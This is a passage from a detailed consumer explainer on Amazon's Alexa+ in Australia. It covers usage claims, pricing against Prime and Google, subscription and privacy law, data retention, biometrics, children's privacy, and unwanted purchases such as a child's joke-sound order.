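Amazon could avoid this by comparing the same people before and after they switched, and its wording suggests it may have done so. Novelty would still be a problem, because people experiment with a new assistant at first and then use it less. Many also got access by buying a new Echo, which could increase use by itself.

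Even if the doubling is real, it may not mean that people are happier. Pogue's argument about Grubhub was a long, useless conversation. The tripling of purchases is hard to judge without the starting point, since it could mean that a customer went from one voice purchase a year to three. The claim has also changed in retelling. Mayor wrote in August that "shopping interactions" had tripled, which would include asking the price of a blender without buying it.

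Amazon was in a good position to compare Alexa+ fairly with the original Alexa in Australia, because thousands of people had registered and were waiting for invitations. It could have invited half of them at random and left the others on the original Alexa for three months. Both groups would have wanted Alexa+, so keenness wouldn't explain a difference between them. Amazon would have had to count anyone who switched back as part of the Alexa+ group, or the results would have left out the least satisfied customers.

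Amazon could measure quality better by counting completed requests, repeated requests and cancelled orders than by counting conversations. A fair test of reliability would give both assistants the same tasks many times, because the mistake about Lake Neufeld did not recur when the reviewer tried to reproduce it.

### How many people go back to the original?

Customers can try Alexa+ and return to the original, so the share who switch back would be a good measure of satisfaction. In the interview with Long, Butti spoke instead about customers who stop using Alexa, saying their number is "very, very small" but giving no figure. Butti also said customers had never been more loyal than in the past 12 months. In Australia, those months came before Alexa+ was available, so the loyalty was to the original. The number who stop using Alexa also doesn't count anyone who switched back from Alexa+, because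 they would still be using Alexa.

The other evidence is anecdotal. In 2025, when Alexa+ had reached a million users, TechRadar's *The Alexa+ rollout is finally happening* found mixed reactions on Reddit, though most people seemed satisfied. Amazon later began upgrading American Prime members automatically, and TechRadar reported that users remained divided. The upgrades included people who had never asked for the new assistant, so complaints from them would be unsurprising. At the Australian launch, TechRadar said some Reddit users had switched back to the old Alexa because of the advertisements or the new voices.

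The New York Times reviewer went back to the original Alexa, but Wroclawski, who had been moving a smart home away from Alexa, stopped the move. Their habits may explain the difference. The Times reviewer mostly wanted music, timers and the weather, which the original already did well, while Wroclawski has more than 70 connected devices.

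## What does it cost, and how does that compare with the alternatives?

After the free Early Access period, Alexa+ comes with Prime at no extra charge or costs AU$29.99 a month on its own. Prime costs much less than that, even after Amazon's October 2026 price rise, so it is the cheaper way to pay for Alexa+, including for people who never use the rest of Prime.

| Way to pay after Early Access | 12 months at launch prices | 12 months at current prices |
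|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ alone, AU$29.99 a month | AU$359.88 | AU$359.88 |
| Prime, paid monthly | AU$119.88 (AU$9.99 a month) | AU$155.88 (AU$12.99 a month) |
| Prime, paid yearly | AU$79 | AU$99 |

New members have paid the higher Prime price since 21 October and existing members since 25 November, according to Information Age's *Amazon hikes annual Prime membership from $79 to $99* (2026). People who had already paid for a year will presumably pay it when they renew. Paying yearly is cheaper for anyone who stays at least eight months. Someone who wants Alexa+ for only one month still saves AU$17 by choosing Prime.

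Amazon charges the fee only after Early Access, so paying it doesn't get anyone into the program, contrary to what EFTM suggested on launch day. People who don't want to pay can keep the original Alexa.

When Alexa+ launched, TechRadar wondered whether adding it to Prime would raise the membership price. The price rose 11 weeks later, but nobody has shown that Alexa+ caused the increase. Amazon told members that the new price reflected a growing range of products and benefits, while TechRadar's *Amazon hikes Prime membership by up to 30% in Australia* reported that the benefits hadn't changed. An Amazon spokesperson pointed to additions over the previous six months, a period that includes the Alexa+ launch. Even if Alexa+ accounted for the whole increase, it would cost members AU$20 a year, or AU$36 if they pay monthly, whether or not they own an Echo.

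### Why does one benefit cost more than the whole membership?

Companies that sell products as a bundle usually charge more for the bundle than for any single item in it. Amazon does the reverse with Alexa+, and a short calculation shows how little sense the separate plan makes for a buyer. Let *a* be what Alexa+ is worth to someone over a year, and *r* what the rest of Prime is worth to them. After paying, they are better off by:

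Alexa+ alone: *a* − 359.88

Prime, paid yearly: *a* + *r* − 99

Prime and the separate plan both include Alexa+, but the separate plan costs AU$260.88 a year more. It is the better choice only for a buyer who would pay more than that each year to avoid having free delivery and Prime Video.

The fee can be useful to Amazon even if nobody pays it. People judge a price partly by the prices next to it, and AU$99 a year for Prime looks cheap beside AU$359.88 for Alexa+ alone. The high fee also makes Alexa+ look like a valuable gift to members. Most importantly, it steers people who want only the assistant into Prime, which encourages them to shop at Amazon. If Alexa+ alone cost AU$4.99 a month, or about AU$60 a year, some of those people would never join Prime.

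EFTM asked Amazon's Michele Butti about this oddity. The question surprised Butti because the interviewer used Prime a lot. Butti recalled Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, saying that "it has to be irresponsible for a customer not to get Prime". On this view, video, delivery, music and Alexa+ can each be worth more to a customer than the entire membership fee.

That may well be true, since a frequent shopper could save more than AU$99 a year on delivery alone. But it doesn't explain the price of Alexa+, which is what EFTM had asked about. EFTM's own explanation, that "even Amazon doesn't really want you to pay that", fits the numbers better. The share of Alexa+ users who pay the separate fee would help to settle the matter, but Amazon hasn't published it.

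A few people will probably pay anyway. Some avoid Prime on principle, or because free delivery tempts them to buy things. Others may not compare the two prices, which would cost them AU$260.88 a year.

### How do other countries compare?

Amazon uses the same pricing structure everywhere, but the gap between the Alexa+ and Prime prices varies by country. The Alexa+ fees below come from Amazon. The American Prime price comes from Insurance Journal's *FTC Sues Amazon for Hindering Consumer Attempts to Cancel Prime* (2023), and the British one from Associated Press' *Amazon Prime fees are going up in Europe, citing rising costs* (2022). Both Prime prices may have risen since, which would narrow the gap.

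| Country | Alexa+ alone, per month | Alexa+ alone, 12 months | Prime, paid yearly | Alexa+ as a multiple of Prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AU$29.99 | AU$359.88 | AU$99 (2026) | 3.6 |
| Britain | £19.99 | £239.88 | £95 (2022) | 2.5 |
| United States | US$19.99 | US$239.88 | US$139 (2023) | 1.7 |
| Canada | C$27.99 plus tax | C$335.88 plus tax | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Japan | ¥3,000 | ¥36,000 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

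Australia's gap is the widest of the three because Prime is cheap there. Reuters converted A$79 to US$54.40 on 30 June 2026. At that rate, the Australian fee for Alexa+ is about US$20.65 a month, close to the American fee, but a year of Prime costs about US$68, roughly half the American price.

What each plan includes also varies by country. In India, only full Prime includes Alexa+, so Prime Lite and Prime Shopping Edition members have to pay for it separately. In Brazil, people who pay the separate fee also get two terabytes of photo storage.

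Americans without Prime have a free option that Australians appear to lack. They can type questions to Alexa+ in a browser or the phone app, within usage limits, according to Amazon (2026). Amazon describes this as a US offer, and its Australian terms list only Prime and the AU$29.99 plan. The free version doesn't work on speakers, so it competes more with ChatGPT than with the full assistant.

### What does Amazon get out of it?

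Alexa has been expensive for Amazon. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that the company's devices business lost more than US$25 billion from 2017 to 2021, though Alexa and Echo account for only part of that because the business also includes Kindle and Fire TV. Amazon had hoped that people with a cheap speaker would buy more from it, but it earns nothing when they set a timer or turn on a lamp.

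LLMs add to Alexa's running costs, but Amazon hasn't published what a request costs. To illustrate with invented figures, if a household makes 1,000 requests a month at a tenth of a cent each, they cost Amazon AU$12 a year. At one cent each, they cost AU$120, which is more than the household pays for a year of Prime.

This gives Amazon a financial as well as a technical reason to send easy requests to small models and keep outputs short. It may also explain why the free American version has usage limits. Some of the spending goes to Anthropic, which supplies models for Alexa+ and in which Amazon had invested US$8 billion (Goldman, 2025, *Amazon's new AI-powered Alexa is finally here*).

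Amazon can recover the money by keeping people in Prime. At the lower invented cost of AU$12 per member, membership fees would cover Alexa+ if about one in eight members stayed only because of it (12 ÷ 99). The share needed could be higher, because Amazon also has to pay for those members' deliveries and videos, or lower, because it profits from what they buy. At AU$120 per member, fees alone could not cover Alexa+, because each member pays only AU$99.

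Keeping Prime members may be getting harder in Australia. Prime Video's share of viewership fell to 23% in 2025 from 34% a year earlier, according to a government survey reported by Information Age. The analyst firm Telsyte still counted 5.1 million Prime Video subscribers in the year to June 2025, second to Netflix with 6.4 million, and found that the average monthly streaming budget had risen 18% to AU$42. People can cancel a streaming service when they finish a series, but an assistant is harder to give up because they would have to set up the family's calendar, recipes and Routines again elsewhere.

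Shopping is another source of income. American purchases reportedly tripled, but that doesn't show how much Amazon earns from them. Advertising could bring in more. Amazon added advertisements to Prime Video in Australia in July 2024 and charged AU$2.99 a month to remove them, and some American users already complain about advertisements on Alexa+. "No extra charge" therefore doesn't rule out advertisements for Australian members later.

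### Is Google cheaper?

Google is Amazon's main rival in Australian homes, where its Nest speakers rank ahead of Alexa. The AAP report in Michael West Media attributes this ranking to unnamed "surveys", which it also cites for its estimate that over a third of households own a smart speaker. It gives no survey dates or market shares, so readers can't check the data or tell how far Amazon trails Google. The figures also predate Alexa+, which launched the day AAP published them.

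Google began replacing its older assistant in Australia about four months before Amazon did. It announced early access on 10 April in *Try the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* (2026) and said the core upgrade came at no extra cost. Gemini is Google's family of AI models. According to Man of Many, some of the most advertised features, including Gemini Live (for longer conversations) and camera history search, need a Google Home Premium subscription.

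| Option | Per month | Per year | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Alexa | Free | Free | Commands and simple questions |
| Gemini for Home | Free | Free | More natural commands and questions |
| Alexa+ with Prime | AU$12.99 | AU$99 | Full Alexa+, delivery, video and music |
| Google Home Premium Standard | AU$15 | AU$150 | Gemini Live and 30 days of camera events |
| Google Home Premium Advanced | AU$30 | AU$300 | Google's top plan |
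| Alexa+ alone | AU$29.99 | AU$359.88 | Full Alexa+ |

Google's prices come from its Australian store and match those TechRadar reported when Alexa+ launched. TechRadar concluded that Alexa+ was better value for Prime members. That is true of the paid plans, since a year of Prime costs AU$51 less than a year of Google's Standard plan and includes far more than an assistant.

The comparison leaves out Google's free version. A household without Prime can use an LLM-based assistant on a Google speaker for free, but has to pay Amazon at least AU$12.99 a month once Early Access ends. Google is cheaper for someone who mostly wants to control lights, set timers and ask the occasional question.

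Google also has the advantage for households with security cameras. Its Standard plan includes camera history, whereas adding Ring Home Premium (AU$29.95 a month) to monthly Prime brings the total to AU$42.94 a month. The Ring and Google plans have different features, though, so they are worth comparing closely.

For most people, the speaker they already own will matter more than any of these differences. Google's newest speaker costs AU$199, according to Finder's *Google Home Speaker is finally here* (2026). An Echo owner who bought one and paid for a year of the Standard plan would spend AU$349 to equip a single room, compared with AU$99 to join Prime and keep using every compatible Echo in the house. Google reduced that cost by including six months of Premium for new subscribers who bought the speaker before 30 September.

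Apple charges no subscription for Siri, which comes with its phones and HomePod speakers and controls accessories that work with Apple's home system. Siri is the obvious assistant to try first in a home that already has those accessories, but it is a poor reason to replace a house full of Echo devices.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT also have voice modes, and EFTM compared conversations with Alexa+ to those with ChatGPT. These chatbots suit people who want to talk through an idea on their phone better than a family that wants anyone in the kitchen to be able to turn off the lights. TechRadar doubted that Australians would switch to Alexa+ from the chatbot they already use, but they can use both, for example by planning a holiday with ChatGPT and setting timers with Alexa.

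### What does the law say about subscriptions?

On 2 July 2026, Australia's Parliament passed a ban on subscription traps that takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the Treasury's *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned* (2026). The minister gave the example of a subscription that takes 30 seconds to join and half a day to leave.

Existing law already prohibits misleading conduct, unconscionable conduct and unfair contract terms. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national regulator, had argued for years that these laws left gaps, especially online. The Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026) records that a Law Council committee questioned whether there was a gap, while consumer groups said the draft relied too heavily on making companies disclose things and too little on making them behave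 fairly.

Under the new rules, before customers sign up, a company must tell them that they are entering a subscription, what they will pay, how it renews and how to end it. Customers who joined online must be able to cancel online, and the company can require only the steps that are reasonably necessary. The law firm DLA Piper's *Australia introduces new unfair trading practices laws, expanded drip pricing protections* (2026) puts the possible penalties for a corporation at more than AU$100 million.

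The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that it duped people into joining Prime and made cancelling so laborious that staff called the process the Iliad, after Homer's long poem. Amazon settled in September 2025 for US$2.5 billion.

The new Australian law also covers free periods that automatically become paid subscriptions. Early Access would count if Amazon automatically starts billing people without Prime AU$29.99 when it ends, but not if Amazon returns them to the original Alexa until they choose to pay. Amazon says access in India "will not auto-renew" for customers without full Prime, but it makes no such promise in its Australian terms. Early Access in Australia may also end before the law begins, so people without Prime may want to check their account's subscription settings.

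They can't count on a legal right to a reminder either. The government said in November 2025 that companies would have to notify customers before a free trial ends. But the Act leaves such notices to regulations, which the government had not made by 20 July 2026, according to DLA Piper.

The new law also bans conduct that is likely to harm consumers and either manipulates them or unreasonably distorts the conditions in which they make decisions. Charging more for Alexa+ than for Prime probably doesn't break that rule, because both prices are public and the law isn't meant to ban ordinary marketing. A sign-up page that offered the AU$29.99 plan and hid the cheaper Prime membership would be harder to defend, but Amazon has good reason to mention Prime.

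### Could the Microsoft case affect Alexa+?

In a case filed in October 2025, the ACCC is suing Microsoft over how it added its AI assistant, Copilot, to existing subscriptions for its Microsoft 365 office software. The Personal plan rose from AU$109 to AU$159 a year, and the Family plan from AU$139 to AU$179. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers that they could accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel.

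Subscribers could also keep their old features at the old price on a "Classic" plan, but they found out about it only after they started to cancel. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft hid the plan deliberately. iTnews reported in *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* that Microsoft offered customers a switch to Classic and a refund after the ACCC sued.

Microsoft admits that its emails didn't mention the Classic plan. It argues that software subscribers expect the product to keep changing, and that Classic was a temporary offer to retain people who were leaving, according to the law firm Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026). Microsoft also says its emails told customers how to manage or cancel their subscriptions. Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle, because a message that sets out a customer's choices can mislead by omitting a cheaper one. That seems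 right, since subscribers may well expect new features without knowing that they can decline them and keep the old price. No judgment had appeared by 5 December 2026.

The Microsoft case differs because Amazon doesn't appear to offer Australians a cheaper Prime membership without Alexa+, so it has no such plan to hide. Members can go back to the original Alexa, but they pay the same for Prime. The Microsoft case would become relevant if Amazon introduced a cheaper membership without Alexa+ and told only customers who were cancelling about it.

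In its case against Amazon, the ACCC alleged in June 2026 that Prime contracts from November 2023 to August 2025 contained unfair terms, which let Amazon make the service worse for more than a million yearly subscribers without compensating them. The main example is the introduction of advertisements on Prime Video. According to Information Age's account of the claim, more than 850,000 people had already paid AU$79 for the year when the advertisements began, and the contract gave them no right to a partial refund.

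These allegations are unproven and concern video, but Alexa+ is about to become another benefit that people pay for a year ahead and Amazon can change during that year. If the court finds the old terms unfair, Amazon will have less freedom to add advertisements to Alexa+ or remove features partway through a year without offering members a partial refund.

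## What happens to the recordings, images and documents it receives?

Amazon stores most of what Alexa+ receives in its cloud and usually keeps it until the customer deletes it or a time limit they set expires. Customers have a lot of control over their voice recordings, but less over the information Amazon extracts from their conversations, documents and emails. For example, deleting an uploaded file doesn't necessarily delete the text Amazon extracted from it.

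Amazon has told Australians about the main settings but few of the details. According to its launch statement, a privacy dashboard lets them listen to what Alexa heard, review the files they have shared and change how long Amazon stores their recordings. The detailed rules come from documents written for American customers, mainly the Alexa FAQs, *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* and the *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026). These list the same controls, so they probably describe the Australian service fairly well, but Australians should check the terms on Amazon's Australian site.

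| Data | How long Amazon keeps it by default | Who else may see it | Training and improvement | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice recordings | No limit stated | The account holder and a few human reviewers | Trains models | Delete, set a limit, don't save, or restrict their use |
| Transcripts and typed requests | No limit stated | The same people, plus outside developers | Trains models | Delete or set a limit |
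| Preferences and notes | No limit stated | Anyone using the device can hear notes | Improves services | Review notes |
| Uploaded files | No limit stated | Not stated | Improves services | Delete the file |
| Linked email | No limit stated | Not stated | Improves services | Unlink the account |
| Voice ID | Until 18 months pass without a match | Outside developers may get an ID number | Improves voice recognition | Delete |
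| Visual ID | Until 18 months pass without a match | Not stated | Improves recognition of that person | Delete |
| Ring footage | Not stated for Alexa+ | Not stated for Alexa+ | Not stated for Alexa+ | Not stated for Alexa+ |

"Improves services" is a broad phrase, and Amazon doesn't rule out training models on files and emails. Its American terms list "content from the use of our services" as a source of training data, and advise people not to share sensitive personal data with Alexa if they don't want Amazon to use it in these ways.

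### Does an Echo send everything people say near it?

By default, the device sends nothing until it detects the wake word. Then a light turns blue and the device streams the request to Amazon, along with a fraction of a second of sound from before the wake word. Amazon's servers check for the wake word again and end the stream if they don't find it.

The device still sends some speech that wasn't meant for it. It may mistake the name "Alex" for the wake word, or react to someone saying "Alexa" on television. By the time the servers detect the error, they have already received a little audio. Users can find these recordings in their Alexa history and delete them.

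Follow-Up Mode adds another risk, because someone who asks Alexa about the weather and then turns to talk to a visitor may send Amazon part of that conversation. The mode stays on even if the customer goes back to the original Alexa. On some Echo Show models, people can also interrupt Alexa without the wake word when the camera detects that they are facing the screen.

Users can turn off Follow Up Mode in the settings or by saying "Alexa, turn off Follow Up Mode". The microphone-off button is safer for private conversations because it cuts power to the microphones.

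### How long does Amazon keep recordings?

Amazon makes a text transcript of each spoken request. Customers can choose how long it keeps both the sound and the text.

| Setting | Recordings | Transcripts and typed requests | Effect on Voice ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic deletion | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | None |
| Delete after 18 months | 18 months | 18 months | May stop working |
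| Delete after 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | May stop working |
| Don't save recordings | Amazon deletes them after processing | 30 days | Amazon deletes it |

Amazon counts the retention period from the last request in a "chat", its term for a group of related requests. "Don't save recordings" is the strictest setting for both text and sound. Its name could mislead people, because Amazon still receives every recording and keeps a written version for a month.

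Deletion has other limits. If a user reports a problem or clicks the thumbs-down icon, Amazon keeps a copy of the relevant text even after the user deletes the original. It may also keep records of what Alexa did, copies it has separated from the customer's identity, and any model it has already trained on the data. Amazon warns that Alexa may misinterpret a spoken request to delete something, so using the app is safer.

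Amazon stores Alexa history separately for each national store, so Australians who have switched from the American store to the Australian one must delete their history in both.

### Who can hear or read it?

Amazon employs people to review what it calls "an extremely small sample" of interactions. A reviewer might notice that Alexa misheard "Austin" as "Boston", or check whether an answer about the news was accurate. Customers can stop Amazon using their voice recordings to improve its services, but Amazon doesn't describe a similar option for transcripts, typed requests or uploaded files.

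It isn't clear how many Australian recordings Amazon uses. In August 2024, Senator Varun Ghosh asked Matt Levey, Amazon's head of public policy for Australia and New Zealand, about this at a parliamentary inquiry into AI. Levey said Amazon used a limited number of recordings worldwide and that any customer could opt out, but he had no figures for Australia, according to *Alexa* (Pash, 2024) in the trade publication AdNews.

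Outside developers can receive the text of a request but not the recording. With Alexa+, Amazon may also send them details from earlier conversations. In Amazon's example, a user asks a music service for a holiday playlist, and Amazon may tell the service about the user's earlier chats about snorkelling gear and beaches. That might improve the playlist, but few people would expect a music service to receive this information.

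Amazon can also use requests to choose advertisements, so someone who asks for recipes may see ones for cooking utensils. Customers can turn off personalised advertisements from Amazon on Alexa, but they can't turn off all advertisements. The setting doesn't cover Fire TV or the Amazon Music app.

### What about memories, documents and emails?

The Australian guide encourages people to tell Alexa+ details such as their frequent flyer number or that their partner dislikes coriander. Amazon stores some of these details as notes, and anyone who uses the household's devices may be able to ask for them. Alexa+ is therefore a bad place to store a door code or a gift idea in a shared house. Deleting voice recordings doesn't delete the notes or the preferences Alexa+ has learned.

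When someone uploads a document or photo, Amazon extracts the text or writes a description of the image and stores this with the file. Users can delete the file, but Amazon may keep the extracted text, the description and a summary. If a parent uploads a school newsletter and later deletes it, Amazon may therefore still have its contents, including the names of other people's children.

If a customer links an email account, Amazon also stores content from the emails, such as contacts and coming events. It uses this content to help with that customer's messages and to improve its services. Amazon explains how to unlink an account but not whether this deletes what it has already stored. Anyone who only wants help with one email could forward it to Alexa instead.

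### How does it store voices and faces?

For Voice ID, Amazon turns recordings into an acoustic model, a mathematical description of how someone speaks, and stores it in the cloud. For Visual ID, it turns images of someone's face into a set of numbers, which it acknowledges "may be considered biometric data in some locations". Biometric data describes a physical characteristic that can identify a person. It is sensitive partly because people can't change their face after a leak the way they can change a password.

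Visual ID and Voice ID are both optional. To create a Visual ID, the user has to select "Agree & Continue", according to Amazon's American help page *Enroll in Visual ID on Your Echo Devices with a Camera*. Deleting a Visual ID also deletes the images Amazon used to create it. Deleting a Voice ID also deletes the recordings if Alexa learned the voice from set phrases, but if it learned the voice during ordinary conversation, the recordings stay in the history until the user deletes them separately.

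Amazon doesn't clearly explain where it stores the numerical data used to recognise a face. The Echo uses its camera to recognise people and may then send a signal to the cloud, for example to fetch someone's reminders. Echo devices with cameras also send Amazon data about simpler events, such as a person being nearby. People who don't want this can turn the camera off, and some models have a physical shutter.

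### What about Ring cameras and smart home devices?

Amazon's Australian launch statement and guide don't explain how long Alexa+ keeps the results of its analysis of Ring footage, whether staff can view the footage or whether Amazon trains models on it. These questions don't only affect the customer, because a doorbell camera also films couriers, neighbours and children walking past. Amazon should answer them before the Ring connection launches, if it hasn't already launched.

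Deleting Alexa's records probably doesn't delete Ring video. According to the FAQs, the maker of a smart home device may hold its own data, even when the maker is Amazon, so Ring owners would also need to check the settings in Ring's app.

Alexa also receives information from lights, locks and thermostats, even when people operate them by hand. Over time, this can show when a family gets up and when the house is empty. Customers can have Amazon delete the history after 3 or 18 months, but Amazon may keep a summary, for example that someone usually turns the thermostat down at night.

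### What changed in March 2025?

On 28 March 2025, Amazon removed "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", a setting that processed requests on the device instead of in the cloud. Only some customers in the United States had it. It worked on the latest Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon will listen to all your voice recordings if you use Alexa*. Amazon moved customers who used it to "Don't save recordings" unless they chose another setting.

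SBS's *How much information are the smart speakers in your home absorbing?* reported that Amazon never offered this setting outside the United States. Australians therefore didn't lose it, and their requests were already going to the cloud.

A second change probably did affect them. *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent* (Reid, 2025) explained that people who chose "Don't save recordings" would lose Voice ID and the features that depend on it, such as personal calendars. Amazon uses saved recordings to build and update each person's acoustic model.

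That explains why Voice ID would get worse without recordings, but not why it has to stop. The acoustic model is separate from the recordings, so Amazon could presumably delete them and keep the model. Voice ID might become less accurate as a child's voice changed, for instance, but some families would accept that for more privacy.

### What did Australian researchers object to?

Kathy Reid, a doctoral researcher at the Australian National University, argued that the changes forced people to choose between privacy and useful features. An assistant that books and buys things needs a lot of information about its user, and Voice ID helps Amazon link preferences to a particular person. Reid expected Amazon to profit by acting as an intermediary between customers and businesses, for example by charging a restaurant service for referrals.

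The article first appeared as The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025). The headline is roughly right about requests addressed to the speaker, but readers could easily think it covers everything they say near one. ADM+S Centre's *Amazon's new Alexa policy sparks privacy concerns* (2025) caused similar confusion by reporting that Amazon now received "all audio captured" by its speakers in Australia and elsewhere. It added that users could opt out, but they could only stop Amazon from saving the recordings, not from receiving them.

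That article was about an ABC interview with Daniel Angus, a professor at the ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making. Angus called the change "diabolical" and said it broke users' trust. Angus argued that Amazon was collecting more data to feed excitement about AI and protect its market position, and that stronger privacy law was the remedy.

Amazon told SBS that it was focusing on the privacy controls that customers used most and that worked well with generative AI, which relies on its cloud. Reid's figures show that only about 0.03% of Echo users had turned on local processing, which supports Amazon's point about use. But Amazon offered the setting on only three models in one country, so few people could have used it, and it was off by default.

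The second part of Amazon's reply is partly right, since an Echo can't run a large language model, but that doesn't mean every request has to leave the house. Umar Iqbal, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, told WashU there were more private ways to combine devices with LLMs, citing Apple's more selective use of the cloud. Reid suggested Home Assistant Voice Preview, which can process speech at home but does less and suits people who enjoy tinkering.

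Australians never had the setting, so "diabolical" is too strong a word for its loss. James Parker, who studies machine listening at the University of Melbourne, raised a more lasting concern. He told SBS that companies reassure people by pointing to the wake word, then gradually weaken its role for convenience. Alexa+ fits this description, since Amazon turns on Follow-Up Mode for everyone who joins.

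The handling of recordings matters most to people who depend on voice control. The 14 people with disability in a University of Queensland project found voice control useful, but many wanted to keep control of their recordings. Vision Australia, which teaches older people with vision impairments to use Echo speakers, said some clients unplugged them between uses, which protects their privacy but prevents the speakers from giving reminders.

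### What about guests and children?

Under Amazon's American terms, the account holder accepts the agreement on behalf of everyone who uses Alexa on the account. A guest who asks Alexa for a song may not know these terms exist, but the recording goes into the host's history, where the host can play it back. Hosts can avoid recording guests without their knowledge by telling them about the speaker or turning off its microphones.

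The Privacy Act, Australia's main privacy law, generally doesn't cover what people do in their own household, so a guest who objected would have to complain about Amazon, not the host. Since 2025, people have also been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy, as Mallesons' *Privacy Law Annual Update 2025* (2025) notes. A recorded song request is unlikely to qualify, but a guest secretly watched through an Echo Show's camera would have a much stronger case.

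Amazon sets no minimum age for Alexa, according to eSafety. Parents can turn on Amazon Kids, a version for children, but Amazon says in its American FAQs that it uses children's recordings and transcripts to train models too. A parent can also create a Voice ID so that Alexa switches to the children's version when it hears the child. If Alexa doesn't recognise the voice, the parental controls don't apply. Turning on Amazon Kids for the whole device is more reliable, though adults then get the children's version as well.

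Reid notes that Amazon was previously penalised US$25 million in the United States for unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings. Amazon responded that it had discussed the design of Amazon Kids with the regulator before launch, and that parents had to give consent and could choose whether it kept any recordings.

### Does Australian law require consent for Voice ID and Visual ID?

The Privacy Act treats biometric information as sensitive when a company uses it to identify people automatically, and companies generally need consent to collect sensitive information. Selecting "Agree & Continue" is good evidence that the person selecting it consents. Consent is less clear for someone whose voice Alexa learns during a conversation, because it depends on what Alexa tells them first.

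The main Australian decisions on facial recognition in everyday settings concern shops. In 2021, the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), found that 7-Eleven had broken the law by collecting faceprints from customers who answered surveys on tablets in its stores. It ruled against the hardware chain Bunnings in 2024 and Kmart in 2025. In February 2026, a tribunal partly overturned the Bunnings decision. It accepted that Bunnings could scan faces without consent to combat serious crime in its stores, but found that the company hadn't informed shoppers properly.

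Amazon couldn't rely on that reasoning to deliver a reminder about walking the dog. The Bunnings case also matters for guests, because the law applied even to shoppers whose faces matched nobody and whose data Bunnings deleted almost immediately. To recognise a resident, an Echo Show presumably has to examine other people's faces too. Amazon might argue that it collects nothing from guests if the comparison stays on the device, but it hasn't explained whether the comparison stays there.

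Neither the OAIC nor eSafety appears to have issued a decision or statement on Alexa+. The OAIC's updated guidance on facial recognition, published in August 2026, is for retail spaces. eSafety's guide to Alexa provides general information, and eSafety notes that it is not an assessment.

### Can Amazon send the data overseas?

Under its American terms, Amazon may store information outside the user's country. It hasn't said where it keeps Australians' recordings. Under the Privacy Act, a company that discloses personal information to someone overseas must first take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient follows Australia's privacy principles. The company usually remains responsible if the recipient breaks them.

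A company can avoid this duty if it tells customers that the protection won't apply and they consent anyway. The *Australia Addendum* from Fundbox, an unrelated finance company, gives an example of such a clause. A general warning about foreign servers isn't enough. The rule may also matter less if Amazon's American company collects the recordings directly, because then no Australian company discloses them. The Privacy Act can still apply to a foreign company that does business in Australia.

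### Will Amazon have to explain automated decisions?

From 10 December 2026, companies must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty covers decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*. The policy must list the kinds of personal information and decisions involved, as Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* sets out. The duty doesn't entitle a customer to an explanation of a particular decision.

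Most of what Alexa+ does, such as choosing a song or turning on the air conditioning, is too minor to count because it doesn't significantly affect anyone's rights. Advertising is harder to classify, and the OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) includes a discriminatory job advertisement among its fictional edge cases. If Amazon used conversations with Alexa+ to decide who saw job advertisements, it might have to disclose that.

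### Would the new children's code cover Alexa+?

The Children's Online Privacy Code will probably set stricter rules for online services that children are likely to use. The OAIC released a draft on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 5 June. It must register the final version by 10 December, according to OAIC's *Children's Online Privacy Code*. As of 5 December, registration was unconfirmed. The code may take effect later than its registration, according to Mallesons' *OAIC consults on new Children's Online Privacy Code* (2026).

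The draft covers more than social media and websites. DLA Piper's *Australia exposure draft of Children's Online Privacy Code signals tougher standards* (2026) reports that it is meant to include internet-connected baby monitors. A speaker that answers children's questions seems at least as likely to be covered, and Amazon's Australian guide suggests using Alexa+ to send announcements to "the kids' playroom". The code would probably apply to ordinary Alexa+ as well as Amazon Kids, because it covers services that children are likely to use, even if the company didn't design them for children.

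Under the draft, a company could by default collect from a child only the information that was strictly necessary. It would need consent for other uses, from a parent if the child was under 15. Children could also ask the company to destroy their information. Amazon would probably need consent to train models on a child's recordings, since Alexa can set a timer without that training. It isn't obvious from the draft what would happen to a model that Amazon had already trained on those recordings.

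Companies would also have to take reasonable steps to find out a user's age before collecting personal information. That is difficult with a shared speaker, because a visiting child can start a recording with one word. Amazon could try to estimate age from the voice, but it would have to analyse everyone's voice. It would be less intrusive to ask the account holder whether children live in or visit the home and, if so, apply the stricter rules to the whole device.

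## What protects users when it makes a mistake?

Users have to catch most mistakes themselves. Amazon says Alexa+ asks for confirmation before it orders anything, but customers have to turn on the stricter controls, and most of those cover only purchases. Australian consumer law can help people get their money back. The online safety codes that began in March 2026 probably place only light duties on Alexa+.

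### Unwanted purchases and bookings

Alexa+ can place an unwanted order because it mishears a word or guesses the wrong product, or because it correctly understands a request that it shouldn't carry out. According to Tom's Guide's *My kids bought 'Extreme Fart Extension' for Alexa+*, an American journalist overheard Alexa+ announce during the Black Friday sales, apparently in 2025, that it had ordered a pack of joke sounds for the journalist's young children. Within seconds the sounds were playing all over the house. Asking for confirmation is a weak safeguard in such cases, because a child can also confirm the order.

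The original Alexa also made mistakes. The AI Incident Database records that it sent a six-year-old in Dallas a US$170 dollhouse and about 1.8 kilograms of biscuits.

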